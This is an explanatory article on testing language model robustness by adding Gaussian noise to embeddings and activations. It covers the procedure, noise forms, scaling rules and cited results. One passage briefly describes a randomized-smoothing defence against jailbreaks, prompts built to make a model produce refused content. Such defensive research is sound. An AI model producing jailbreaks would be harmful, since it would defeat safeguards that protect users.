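# Testing the out-of-distribution robustness of language models with Gaussian input noise

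## What a Gaussian noise test is

A Gaussian noise test measures how much a language model's predictions worsen when a researcher adds random numbers to the vectors that stand for words inside the model. For example, given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model converts each piece of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers), processes those vectors, and returns a probability for every possible next word. A capable model puts much of the probability on "Seattle". The researcher then runs the same prompt again, but adds random numbers to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the model processes them. The probability of "Seattle" usually falls, and the size of the fall is the result of the test.

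Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran this comparison on 1,000 factual statements with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise cut the average probability of the correct next word from 27.0% to 8.47%. They damaged the prediction so that they could reset single vectors inside the model to their clean values and see which ones restored the correct prediction. Although they were not studying robustness, the first half of their procedure is effectively a Gaussian noise test, and a robustness researcher can use the drop in probability as a measure of how fragile the model is.

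Little work has used Gaussian noise tests to evaluate language models. Most of the direct evidence comes from a few papers from 2025 and 2026, several of which are preprints.

### From text to a prediction

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's input vector, called its embedding, in a table that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary.

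The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer adds an attention term and the output of a small feed-forward network (MLP) to the current vector. The attention term brings in information from earlier positions, while the MLP works on one position at a time. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, the vector at layer l is h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l), where a is the attention term and m is the MLP term. The vectors that the layers compute are the model's activations. The model uses the last activation at the last position to compute the next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so noise in an embedding passes through every layer, and any of them may shrink or amplify it.

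To score a prediction, researchers look up the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next and compute −ln p. This is the cross-entropy loss for that token. It is 0 if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, about 0.69 at one half, and about 4.6 at one in a hundred. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pₜ )

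Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 16 means the model does as well, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 16 candidates at each step. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens would have a perplexity of 8,192.

The noise itself comes from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero. Its standard deviation, σ, fixes how wide the bell is: about 68% of draws land within σ of zero and about 95% within 2σ. The test draws a fresh number for every coordinate of every vector, which in symbols is

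x′ₜ = xₜ + εₜ, with εₜ ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here xₜ is the embedding of token t. The identity matrix I means that all coordinates receive independent noise with the same variance, so the noise is equally likely to point in any direction.

Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026), in *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, a preprint from LinkedIn, applied exactly this formula to a small GPT-style model that they had trained on the wikitext-103 corpus. Its perplexity on clean text was about 15.7. At σ = 0.05 the median perplexity was 51 times the clean value, and at σ = 0.25 it was 776 times. Multiplying out the second figure gives a perplexity of roughly 12,000, in a model with a vocabulary of 8,192. So the noisy model did worse than an even guess over the whole vocabulary, which can only happen if it placed a lot of its probability on wrong tokens. (The model has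 about 27.5 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. The figures illustrate the test and are no guide to how fragile a commercial system is.)

### Robust to what?

A model's training data contain some topics, styles and spellings often and others rarely. When the model's inputs differ from its training data, the difference is called a distribution shift, and the inputs are called out-of-distribution. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) defines robustness as the degree to which a model's output stays stable or correct when the input is perturbed or comes from a distribution unlike the training distribution.

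In that definition, stable and correct are different properties, since a model that returns the same wrong answer with and without noise is stable. A perturbation is also different from a new distribution. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes natural shift, where the training and test distributions of inputs and answers differ, from adversarial perturbation, where a particular input X becomes X + δ and the right answer stays the same. Gaussian noise also has the form X + δ, which is one reason people confuse it with an attack, but the two differ in who or what chooses δ.

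*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) formally distinguishes robustness to random corruption from robustness to adversarial perturbation for image classifiers. Robustness to random corruption is the average accuracy of a classifier f when a randomly drawn corruption c is applied to the input x, E[P(f(c(x)) = y)], where y is the correct label. Adversarial robustness is the classifier's accuracy under the most harmful change δ smaller than some limit b, min P(f(x + δ) = y). Random corruptions are drawn without regard to the classifier, whereas an adversary tailors δ to it.

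In spaces with many dimensions, the average and the minimum can be very far apart. Suppose the loss changes roughly linearly over small steps. A step of a given length then increases the loss most in one particular direction, and a random step of the same length is almost at right angles to that direction. The random step's typical effect is smaller by a factor of √d, where d is the number of coordinates. This factor is about 20 for a single embedding of 384 coordinates, the size in Agarwal and colleagues' model, and about 440 for a passage of 512 such embeddings perturbed together. The linear assumption fails for large steps, so these figures are rough, but they explain how a model can withstand random noise of a given length and still fail under an attack of the same length.

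The two kinds of robustness sometimes improve together. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe Adversarial Logit Pairing, a training method meant to protect image classifiers from attack. Other researchers found a way around it, but a classifier trained with it still changed its predictions 41% less often under ordinary perturbations such as noise and blur. For language models, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, left the text unchanged and varied how the tokenizer splits it. Training on randomly chosen tokenizations made models more robust to both random and adversarial changes. Researchers still have to measure both kinds of robustness, because neither result lets them infer one from the other.

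Under natural shift, the new text comes from different people writing for different purposes, and nobody has perturbed it. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained classifiers on short expert film reviews to tell favourable from unfavourable ones, then tested them on long reviews by ordinary viewers. They also did the reverse. In another experiment, a model called BERT learned from transcribed telephone conversations to judge how two sentences relate logically. It scored 81.4% on further telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations, so the shift barely affected it. An older type of network lost over 35% of its score on a sentence-similarity task when the source of the sentences changed. The researchers excluded adversarial examples because these often have little connection to how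 a system performs in real use.

A model that copes with new domains does not necessarily cope with noise. Earlier work had shown that pretrained transformers, the family that includes BERT and GPT, beat older models on out-of-distribution text. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models and found that the transformers gave less robust representations than the older models when the data contained noise. That noise was in the dataset and was not Gaussian noise on vectors, so the result bears on the present test only by analogy.

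### From photographs to embeddings

The test came to language models from computer vision. Hendrycks and Dietterich took the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 kinds of corruption to them at five levels of severity. Gaussian noise is first on their list, which also includes blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. Such noise occurs in real photographs taken in low light, and it is easy to add artificially because a digital photograph is already a grid of numbers.

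Text is harder to perturb because a word can't be changed by one per cent. One alternative is to corrupt the characters or words themselves. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) did this by feeding 18 language models sentences with random letters swapped in or random words removed. The results then depend heavily on the tokenizer. One wrong letter can make it split a word into several unrelated fragments, so a small edit to the text can greatly change the model's input. At the same rate of corruption, random letters disturbed the token sequence four to ten times as much as missing words did.

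The other option is to leave the tokens alone and perturb their embeddings, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) did this with adversarial perturbations because discrete words do not allow tiny changes. Gaussian noise can be added to the embeddings in the same way. But unlike a noisy photograph, which a camera could have taken, a noisy embedding generally belongs to no token, so no typed sentence could produce it. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether it can stand in for unfamiliar real text.

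The appeal of the method is mostly practical. The researcher keeps the original text and its original answers, and no annotator has to label the perturbation or check whether it changed the meaning. For perplexity, the answers come from the text itself, since the right next token is whatever comes next. A test of natural shift needs fresh data with correct answers, and Hendrycks and colleagues had to split and pair up seven datasets to get theirs. An adversarial test needs an attacker, and its result depends on the quality of the attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that new defences often fail quickly against new attacks. With Gaussian noise, the researcher adjusts only one number, σ, and can plot the model's performance from normal to complete breakdown by raising it from zero. Results at very high σ matter little, because nothing of the sentence survives and no model could answer correctly.

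### Three choices

Anyone who runs the test has to decide where the noise goes, how large it is and what to measure.

Agarwal and colleagues added noise to the embedding of every token, while Meng and colleagues added it only to the embeddings of tokens that name the subject of the sentence. Both used embedding noise, which enters once, at the input. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) instead uses activation noise, adding Gaussian noise to the attention and MLP outputs at every layer for each token of a chosen sentence. Later layers therefore receive new noise in addition to any passed on by earlier layers.

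The effect of a given σ depends on how large the vectors are. Noise with a σ of 0.25 would barely change coordinates of around 10 but would overwhelm coordinates of around 0.02. Agarwal and colleagues fixed σ at values between 0.05 and 0.25, while Meng and colleagues set it to three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings.

A Gaussian noise test can measure correctness or stability. Perplexity and the probability of "Seattle" both measure correctness. Tao and colleagues measured stability by comparing the whole next-token distribution with and without noise. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and never exceeds ln 2. They preferred it to task accuracy because accuracy also depends on how the task is built. A model can also have higher accuracy under noise just because it was more accurate without noise. Effective robustness,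 defined as performance under shift beyond what clean performance predicts, is meant to correct for this.

For this reason, results from different papers are hard to compare. The fall from 27.0% to 8.47% in GPT-2 XL and the 776-fold rise in perplexity in the small GPT both come from Gaussian noise on embeddings. But the two experiments applied the noise to different tokens, scaled it differently and measured different things, so the numbers cannot be used to determine which model is more robust.

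## Where the noise is added and what form it takes

Gaussian noise is added to a language model's embeddings because they are the first vectors in the model with continuous coordinates. The model receives text as a list of token numbers, which are only row labels in the embedding table. Adding 0.3 to a token number gives a row that doesn't exist, and adding 1 gives the next row, whose token may have nothing to do with the original. Perturbing the text itself therefore means replacing, deleting or moving whole units. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) describes several ways to do this: replacing each token, with probability p, by one drawn at random from the vocabulary; swapping words for synonyms; and shuffling the tokens inside a window that covers a share p of the text. Lowering p makes random replacements rarer but not smaller.

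### The procedure

To run the test, the researcher

1. splits the text into tokens and looks up their embeddings x₁, …, xₙ, each with d coordinates;
2. chooses which of the n tokens to perturb;
3. draws d random numbers for each chosen token, εₜ ~ N(0, σ²I), and adds them to its embedding, x′ₜ = xₜ + εₜ;
4. runs the rest of the model on the noisy embeddings and scores its output against the original text;
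5. repeats steps 3 and 4 with new random numbers and averages the scores.

Each token gets its own draw, so two occurrences of "the" in one sentence receive different noise. Adding noise to the embedding table instead would give both occurrences the same error. In GPT-2, it would also corrupt the last step, where the model uses the same table to turn its final activation into next-token probabilities. Adding either kind of noise requires access to the model's internals, so researchers can't use this method on an online service that accepts only text.

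A single draw of noise may do unusually little or much damage, which is why step 5 matters. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) reports GPT-2's scores under noise on the prompt embeddings as averages over three random seeds (starting values of the random number generator). Agarwal and colleagues evaluated each noise setting on 100 random subsamples of their validation text.

Averaging over noise draws gives the typical damage but does not recover the clean output, even though the noise averages to zero. Suppose a unit in the network passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into 0. It returns 0 for an input of exactly 0, but with Gaussian noise added to that input it returns about 0.4σ on average, because the negative draws become 0 and can't offset the positive ones. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) calls this kind of systematic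 shift perturbation-induced bias. It studies random prompt changes that preserve meaning, but the mechanism applies to any random perturbation of a nonlinear network.

The tokens chosen in step 2 depend on the purpose of the test. Scoring running text requires noise on every token, while tracing a single fact requires noise on only one phrase. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) perturbed only the user's part of the prompt to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it has been trained to refuse. They left the embeddings of the system prompt and conversation template clean because an attacker can't alter those parts. The same restriction makes sense in a robustness test of a chat model, because noise on the template could damage the markers that separate the user's words from the model's.

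When a model writes a long answer, each token it produces becomes part of its input, and the researcher has to decide whether to perturb those tokens too. Hase and colleagues perturbed only the prompt. They made ten noisy copies of it, chose each next token by a vote across the copies, and appended that token to all ten without noise. Each copy kept its original noise throughout, and after 20 tokens the model continued from the clean prompt without the noisy copies. When only the prompt is perturbed, a longer answer gives the model more of its own clean text to rely on.

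The number of perturbed tokens also affects the result. Independent noise on n tokens has a total length of about σ√(nd), so perturbing four times as many tokens doubles this length at the same σ.

### Forms of noise

Independent noise has no preferred direction. Hase and colleagues suspected that an embedding's direction carries much of its meaning and that large independent noise would destroy it, so they compared independent noise with three forms defined relative to the embedding's direction. Agarwal and colleagues tried noise with one random direction shared across the whole sequence.

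In the table below, x is an embedding with d coordinates, and u = x/‖x‖ is the unit vector in the same direction. The noise vector z ~ N(0, σ²I) is drawn separately for each token, and z₁ is its first coordinate. The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-wise multiplication. All tokens in a sequence share the random unit vector v, but each has its own aₜ ~ N(0, 1). Typical length means the root-mean-square length of the added noise.

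| Form | Noisy embedding | Typical length | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | x + z | σ√d | Only the average over many draws |
| Shared direction | xₜ + σaₜv | σ | Everything at right angles to v |
| Directional (hard) | x + z₁u | σ | The direction of x, unless the vector flips |
| Directional (soft) | x + z ⊙ u | σ | Coordinates at or near zero |
| Orthogonal | x + (I − uuᵀ)z | σ√(d−1) | The component of the vector along x |

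Hard directional noise only stretches or shrinks the embedding, unless z₁ is negative and larger in magnitude than the embedding's length, which makes the vector point the opposite way. If σ equals the embedding's length, this happens in about 16% of draws.

Soft directional noise multiplies each coordinate of an embedding by its own random factor, 1 + zᵢ/‖x‖, so larger coordinates tend to move more. Despite its name, the noise changes the embedding's direction. If all the coordinates had the same magnitude, soft directional noise would be the same as independent noise with σ divided by √d.

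Orthogonal noise is independent noise with the component along the embedding removed. Adding it rotates the embedding and always makes it longer. In a model with 384-dimensional embeddings, the removed component holds on average only 1/384 of the noise's squared length. Orthogonal and independent noise are therefore nearly the same in such a model and should give similar results at equal σ.

A comparison between independent and hard directional noise at equal σ has the opposite problem, because the independent noise is √d times as long. In Llama-2-7B, one of the two models that Hase and colleagues used, an embedding has 4,096 coordinates, so the independent noise is 64 times as long. If the directional form did less harm at the same σ, its shorter length could explain the difference without reference to meaning. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their σ values for independent and shared-direction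 noise are not comparable. Their largest settings, 0.25 for independent noise and 6.0 for shared-direction noise, differ by a factor of 24 but give similar typical lengths in their model, about 4.9 and 6.

Shared-direction noise imitates a coherent shift of the whole sequence, but because aₜ varies, tokens move by different amounts, and some move backwards along v. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain et al., 2026) uses a stricter version that moves every input by the same vector σv and then rescales it to length 1. Before the rescaling, the difference between any two inputs stays the same. To imitate an update to the underlying model, the paper applies this noise to a single output vector that summarizes a whole text and that a separate safety classifier takes as input. The paper calls this vector an embedding, but the model has computed it from the entire text, so it is an activation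 in the sense used here.

Their work also shows how easily the form of the noise gets confused with its size. They equate σ = 0.02 with a turn of about 1°, which is right for a step of length 0.02 perpendicular to a unit vector. As written, however, their Gaussian formula adds noise with that standard deviation to each of 896 coordinates, which gives the noise a length of about 0.6 and turns the vector by roughly 31°.

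### What the layers do to the noise

Most current language models normalize a vector before each layer works on it, an arrangement known as pre-norm. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, write it as

h(l) = h(l−1) + F(Norm(h(l−1)))

where F stands for the layer's attention and MLP. The common normalization RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, and LayerNorm subtracts their mean first. As Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, describe it, both project the vector onto a sphere. The layer then sees which way the vector points but not how long it was.

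McClendon and colleagues conclude that a layer's computation depends far more on a vector's direction than on its scale. Hard directional noise therefore barely affects the first layer's computation in a model with RMSNorm, unless it flips the embedding. GPT-2 is an exception because it adds a position vector to each embedding before the first layer, so stretching the embedding changes the direction of the sum. Even where the first layer's computation doesn't change, the stretched embedding stays in the running total h, and the noise changes how large it is relative to what later layers add.

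Normalization also spreads noise between coordinates, since all of them share one divisor. The vector (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. If noise adds 5 to the first coordinate, the vector becomes (8, 4), which scales to about (0.89, 0.45). The second coordinate drops from 0.8 to about 0.45 even though noise was added only to the first. Menary and colleagues studied how such rescaling affects attention in models trained on addition. When they perturbed the relevant vector lengths by up to about 10%, sharply focused attention switched to a different token about 1% of the time.

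The same noise has less effect on a longer vector because it changes the vector's direction by a smaller angle. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives this effect for a perturbation of fixed size. In pre-norm models, the vectors tend to grow with depth. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), a theoretical analysis, finds that their variance increases linearly with the number of layers. Noise with a given σ therefore disturbs the vectors less near the output than near the input.

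Although each layer normalizes the copy that it reads, the "h(l−1) +" in the formula carries the original vector forward unnormalized. This is the residual connection. Following the additions through all L layers gives

h(L) = x + ε + (everything the layers added)

so the noise ε from the input is still present at the end, unless some layer has added its opposite. The layers also compute their own additions from noisy inputs, which changes those additions as well. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse* bounds the result heuristically by a product of amplifying and attenuating factors, one pair per layer, and leaves open whether that product grows or shrinks in trained models.

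In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) added Gaussian noise to the output of one layer of LLaMA-2-7B, with a relative noise of 0.01, and compared every later layer with a clean run. Noise added at an early layer usually grew relative to the activations, while noise added at middle and late layers mostly shrank and the perturbed vectors turned back towards their clean directions. When they reduced the relative noise to 0.0001, it grew with depth from each of the early, middle and late layers they tried. Activation vectors get longer with depth, which makes the noise relatively smaller, but this can't be the whole reason for the shrinking because the vectors lengthen in the same way when the noise is tiny. Jing and colleagues suggest that larger noise engages the nonlinear parts of the network, such as normalization and attention, which pull the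 vectors back towards the states the model learned to produce.

Two other measurements partly support this. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), a small perturbation around one token grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off, then shrank in the last ones. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that an injected steering vector, which pushes the model towards a chosen concept, faded over later layers. However, steering vectors are not random, and the decrease in *Chaos in reason* does not match the steady growth that Jing and colleagues saw for tiny noise. Growth in the early layers is therefore better supported than decline in the later ones, and noise added to the embeddings passes through all of the early layers.

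### Embedding noise and activation noise

Embedding noise enters once, whereas activation noise can enter at every layer. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, it entered just before the residual connection added the attention and MLP outputs to the running total. In the notation used earlier, a layer then computes

h(l) = h(l−1) + (a(l) + ε) + (m(l) + ε′)

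with separate draws ε and ε′ at each layer. A model with 32 layers receives 64 doses of noise for each perturbed token. If the layers did nothing but pass the noise along, the variances would add up, and the total noise would be √64 = 8 times as long as a single dose.

Real layers do respond to noise, and Jing and colleagues explain how the total error can still grow when many of the individual disturbances shrink. The error at any depth is the sum of what remains of all the noise added earlier, so it can rise with each addition even while the network is reducing the older noise. The noise added last also has few layers left to reduce it. A model that recovers well from noise added once at the input may therefore perform poorly when noise is added repeatedly, so neither test can replace the other.

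Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rectified Looped Transformer*, ran both kinds of test on the same models. A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same few layers repeatedly, in this case three layers eight times. In the standard design, each loop's output is the next loop's input, but their modified design uses a weighted average of the current loop's input and output, with the weight on the output rising from 1/8 after the first loop to 1 after the last. When they added noise once to the input embeddings, the modified model's final output changed less than the standard model's at every noise level they tried.

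Li and colleagues then added noise at every loop. At a noise level of 0.5, noise on each loop's output raised the loss per token by 0.61 in the modified model and 2.86 in the standard one, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.8 and 17. The modified model had a smaller advantage when they added the noise just after the averaging step. Noise on the first loop's output reaches the next loop at one-eighth of its size, whereas noise added after the averaging enters in full. The standard design has no averaging, so the two positions are the same. Moving the noise by one operation therefore changed how much more robust the modified model looked. These are small models with an unusual architecture, but ordinary transformers also have many possible injection points, and a result means little unless researchers state which one they used.

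### Models that also read images

In a model that accepts images, noise can also be added to the pixels, to the vectors the model computes from them, or to the embeddings of any accompanying text. Li, Gan and Liu (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, studied models in which an object detector first turns each image into a set of vectors, one per region. They added Gaussian noise to the region vectors, v + δᵥ, or to the word embeddings, w + δ_w, but not to the raw pixels. They added the noise during training, as a simple baseline for improving robustness, but the same formulas can be used in a test.

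No user can type a noisy embedding, and similarly there may be no photograph that would produce the perturbed region vectors. But a picture with pixel noise is still an ordinary image file after rounding and clipping to the allowed brightness range, so a user could upload it to a commercial system whose internals are closed to researchers.

Image preprocessing can also change pixel noise before it reaches the model. Shrinking an image by averaging blocks of four pixels, for example, halves the standard deviation of independent noise. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a comparison of models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, notes that one model's preprocessing weakened Gaussian noise more than that of two others. Two systems can therefore receive equally noisy images while their networks receive different amounts of noise. This filtering is part of the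 system's robustness, which matters to someone choosing a robot, but it is a confounder in a study of the network itself.

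## Choosing the size of the noise

A researcher sets the size of Gaussian noise with σ, the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. The model receives whole vectors, though, and a noise vector with thousands of coordinates is much longer than σ. If the vector has d coordinates, its squared length is the sum of d squared draws. Each squared draw averages σ², so the sum averages dσ² and the length is close to σ√d. With σ = 0.01 and d = 4,096, the length is about 0.01 × 64 = 0.64.

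The length of the noise vector hardly varies from draw to draw. A single coordinate often receives almost no noise, but the small and large values even out over 4,096 coordinates. The standard deviation of the length is only about σ/√2, or 0.007 here, so nearly all the noise vectors have lengths between 0.62 and 0.66. Therefore σ determines how far an embedding moves, and only the direction is random.

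### Relative noise

The embedding's length determines whether 0.64 is a large distance. The noise is 1% as long as an embedding of length 64, but just as long as one of length 0.64.

A test at a fixed σ can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose someone multiplies a model's embedding table by 10, then divides the result by 10 just before the first layer. The altered model gives exactly the same outputs as the original for any text a user could type. But if a researcher adds noise straight after the table lookup, the division shrinks the noise too, so the altered model withstands ten times the σ and the test would rank it as far more robust. Models whose embeddings naturally have larger norms can get the same undeserved advantage.

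The remedy is to divide the length of the noise by the length of the vector that receives it. This is the relative noise:

r = ‖ε‖ / ‖x‖ ≈ σ√d / ‖x‖ = σ / s

Here s is the root mean square of the embedding's coordinates. The number of dimensions cancels out, so relative noise also allows comparisons between models of different widths. In the altered model above, the embeddings are ten times as long, so ten times the σ gives the same r and the false advantage disappears. The noise is almost at right angles to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about arctan r, which is roughly 6° for r = 0.1, 45° for r = 1 and 72° for r = 3.

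Relative noise levels can still be hard to compare, partly because a few coordinates can account for most of a vector's length. Suppose one coordinate of a 4,096-dimensional vector is 100 and the others are around 0.5. The vector's length is about 105, so a relative noise of 0.1 requires a σ of about 0.16. That is tiny compared with the large coordinate but about a third of the size of each of the others, so if the model relies on the others, the noise is much stronger than "10%" suggests.

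An embedding's length also doesn't show how far it is from other tokens' embeddings. If all of a model's embeddings share a large common component, they are long but lie close together. Noise that is short relative to their length can then move an embedding past its neighbours.

Researchers also have to choose which length to divide the noise's length by. Embeddings within one model differ in length, so a single σ adds relatively more noise to the shorter ones. A researcher can scale σ to the length of each token's embedding, but then σ changes from token to token. The choice matters even more with activation noise. If an attention output of length 1 is added to a running total of length 20, noise of length 0.5 is 50% of the first and 2.5% of the second.

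### A fixed grid of σ

The simplest rule, which Agarwal and colleagues followed, is to use one fixed list of noise sizes for every model. Other researchers can then repeat the test exactly, without measuring the model first.

A fixed grid of σ values works well for comparing versions of one model that share an embedding table, such as a model before and after training with frozen embeddings, because each σ has the same size relative to the embeddings in both versions. If training has changed the embeddings, the researcher can check whether their average length has changed before trusting the comparison.

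A fixed grid of noise sizes is less useful for comparing unrelated models. It may entirely miss the range over which one model's performance gradually degrades, so that the model appears either unaffected or completely broken at every value.

### A multiple of the embeddings' standard deviation

Meng and colleagues scaled the noise to the model by setting σ = k·s, where s is the standard deviation of the embedding coordinates and k = 3. If the coordinates average about zero, s nearly equals their root mean square, so k is roughly the relative noise of a typical embedding. Their noise was therefore about three times as long as the embeddings it disturbed.

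They needed noise this strong because they were studying how to restore a damaged prediction. At k = 1, the probability of the right answer fell so little that the effect of restoring an activation was hard to see. A robustness test should also show where performance starts to fall, so k = 3 should be near the top of the range it tests.

The rule gives very different values of σ for different models. Meng and colleagues set the noise to 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX, two larger models, to match the size of their embeddings. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) followed the same rule in *Stochastic Chameleons*, a study of how irrelevant context misleads Llama-3, Mistral and Pythia models. They gave a value of 0.3, which is ten times the figure for GPT-NeoX and implies that the embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.1. This single value fits the rule for all three model families only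 if their embeddings have the same standard deviation.

"Three standard deviations" can mean different amounts of noise, depending on how the standard deviation is computed. Meng and colleagues computed it from a sample of text, in which common tokens count many times. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, used the standard deviation of the embedding table, in which every token counts once. If rare tokens have unusually short or long embeddings, the two methods give different σ for the same model. The notation can also cause mistakes, because Meng and colleagues write their noise as N(0; ν), where ν is the standard deviation, and mathematicians usually put the variance in that position. Someone who read 0.03 as a variance would use a σ of about 0.17, nearly six times too large.

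Meng and colleagues also tried two other distributions. One was uniform noise between −3s and 3s, which did less damage than the Gaussian noise. Its standard deviation is only 3s/√3, or about 1.7s, so the weaker effect may come entirely from the noise's shorter length, not from the shape of its distribution.

The other was Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings, so coordinates that rise and fall together in real embeddings also did so in the noise. Apart from the added mean, it was about as long as independent noise with k = 1, but it did enough damage for the experiment to work, while independent noise of that size did not. The added mean may account for part of the difference. Another plausible reason is that real embeddings vary mostly along certain directions, which the model has learned to use, while much of the length of independent noise lies along other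 directions. If so, two kinds of noise with equal relative size can do very different amounts of damage.

It is less clear how much the exact multiple matters. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that overwrite a model's activations, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that Gaussian corruption is highly sensitive to the noise level. They cite a 2023 finding by Zhang and Nanda that the model can recover the right answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than three standard deviations.

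Lu and colleagues found a flatter curve near k = 3. They measured the gap between a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's raw scores (logits) for the right answer and for one chosen wrong answer. Noise on the subject of the sentence reduced this gap by an average of 1.26 at k = 1, 4.91 at k = 2, 5.70 at k = 3 and 6.00 at k = 4. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, a reduction of 1.26 divides the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 3.5, and a reduction of 4.91 divides them by about 135. Most of the reduction appeared between k = 1 and k = 2, and lowering k from 3 to 2 made it only about a seventh smaller.

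The two findings come from different models and measures, so both may be correct. Lu and colleagues also kept only facts on which noise at k = 3 had already done clear damage, which probably made their model look easier to disturb. There is no general reason to use a multiple of three outside the experiment for which Meng and colleagues chose it.

### A fixed total length

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, fixed the total length of the noise over a whole text. They were improving models rather than testing them, and added noise to the embeddings during fine-tuning, a second round of training on a smaller dataset. For a text of L tokens, they drew every coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplied the result by

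α / √(Ld)

where α is a number that the researcher chooses, in their case 5, 10 or 15. A text of 100 tokens in a model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings has 409,600 coordinates. The square root of that is 640, so α = 5 gives a scale of 5/640, or about 0.008 per entry.

This 0.008 is the largest value that an entry can take. The standard deviation of uniform noise is smaller than its maximum by a factor of √3, which makes it about 0.0045 here, so a Gaussian test of the same strength would use σ = 0.0045. Using 0.008 as σ would make the noise 1.7 times too long. The noise added to the whole text has length α/√3, about 2.9, and the noise added to each token has length about 0.29.

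The rule comes from research on adversarial training, which often sets a single limit on the perturbation of a whole input. In a robustness test, this means that longer texts receive weaker noise on each token. With 400 tokens instead of 100, the norm of the noise on each token is halved. A model could then appear more robust on longer texts only because the test is easier. The rule also doesn't adjust for the norm of the embeddings, so the same α gives different relative noise in different models.

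Jain and colleagues compared the noise with the distances between tokens by adding it to the embeddings of 5,200 training examples and finding which token's embedding was then nearest. Every noisy embedding was still closest to its own token's up to α = 15, but some were closer to a different token's from α = 25 upwards. A robustness researcher could use the same check on embeddings that are long but close together. Passing this check doesn't prove that the noise is harmless, because the model processes the noisy vector itself and never rounds it to the nearest token.

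They also compared uniform with Gaussian noise at α = 5. After training on one dataset, the model trained with uniform noise won 62.6% of comparisons against a reference model's answers, as judged by ChatGPT, and the model trained with Gaussian noise won 60.9%. But if the Gaussian numbers had a standard deviation of 1 before scaling, the Gaussian noise was √3 times as long as the uniform noise, so the difference in win rate could reflect the noise's size as well as its shape.

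### Calibration by behaviour

A researcher can also choose σ by raising it until the model's answers begin to change, raising it further until the model fails at simple tasks, and working between those two points. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, researchers at LawZero, a non-profit AI safety organization, did this for eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They were testing whether models can detect disturbances to their activations, so they needed noise strong enough to notice but too weak to stop the model from understanding the question.

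To find the lower bound, they showed the model two sentences, added noise to the activations of one and asked which sentence was noisy. A model that can't detect the noise scores 50%. The lower bound is the largest σ they tried before accuracy moved away from 50%. To find the upper bound, they again added noise to one of two sentences but asked an easy comprehension question, such as which sentence was about animals. The upper bound is the largest σ they tried at which the model still answered at least 95% of these questions correctly.

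The table gives both bounds. The last column comes from a parallel experiment with dropout, which sets a random share of the coordinates to zero and scales up the rest to compensate.

| Model | Lower bound (σ) | Upper bound (σ) | Upper ÷ lower | Upper bound for dropout (share set to zero) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.001 | 0.004 | 4.0 | 0.52 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.003 | 0.010 | 3.3 | 0.46 |
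| Gemma4-31B | 0.006 | 0.014 | 2.3 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.009 | 0.04 | 4.4 | 0.52 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4.0 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.54 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.9 | 0.86 |

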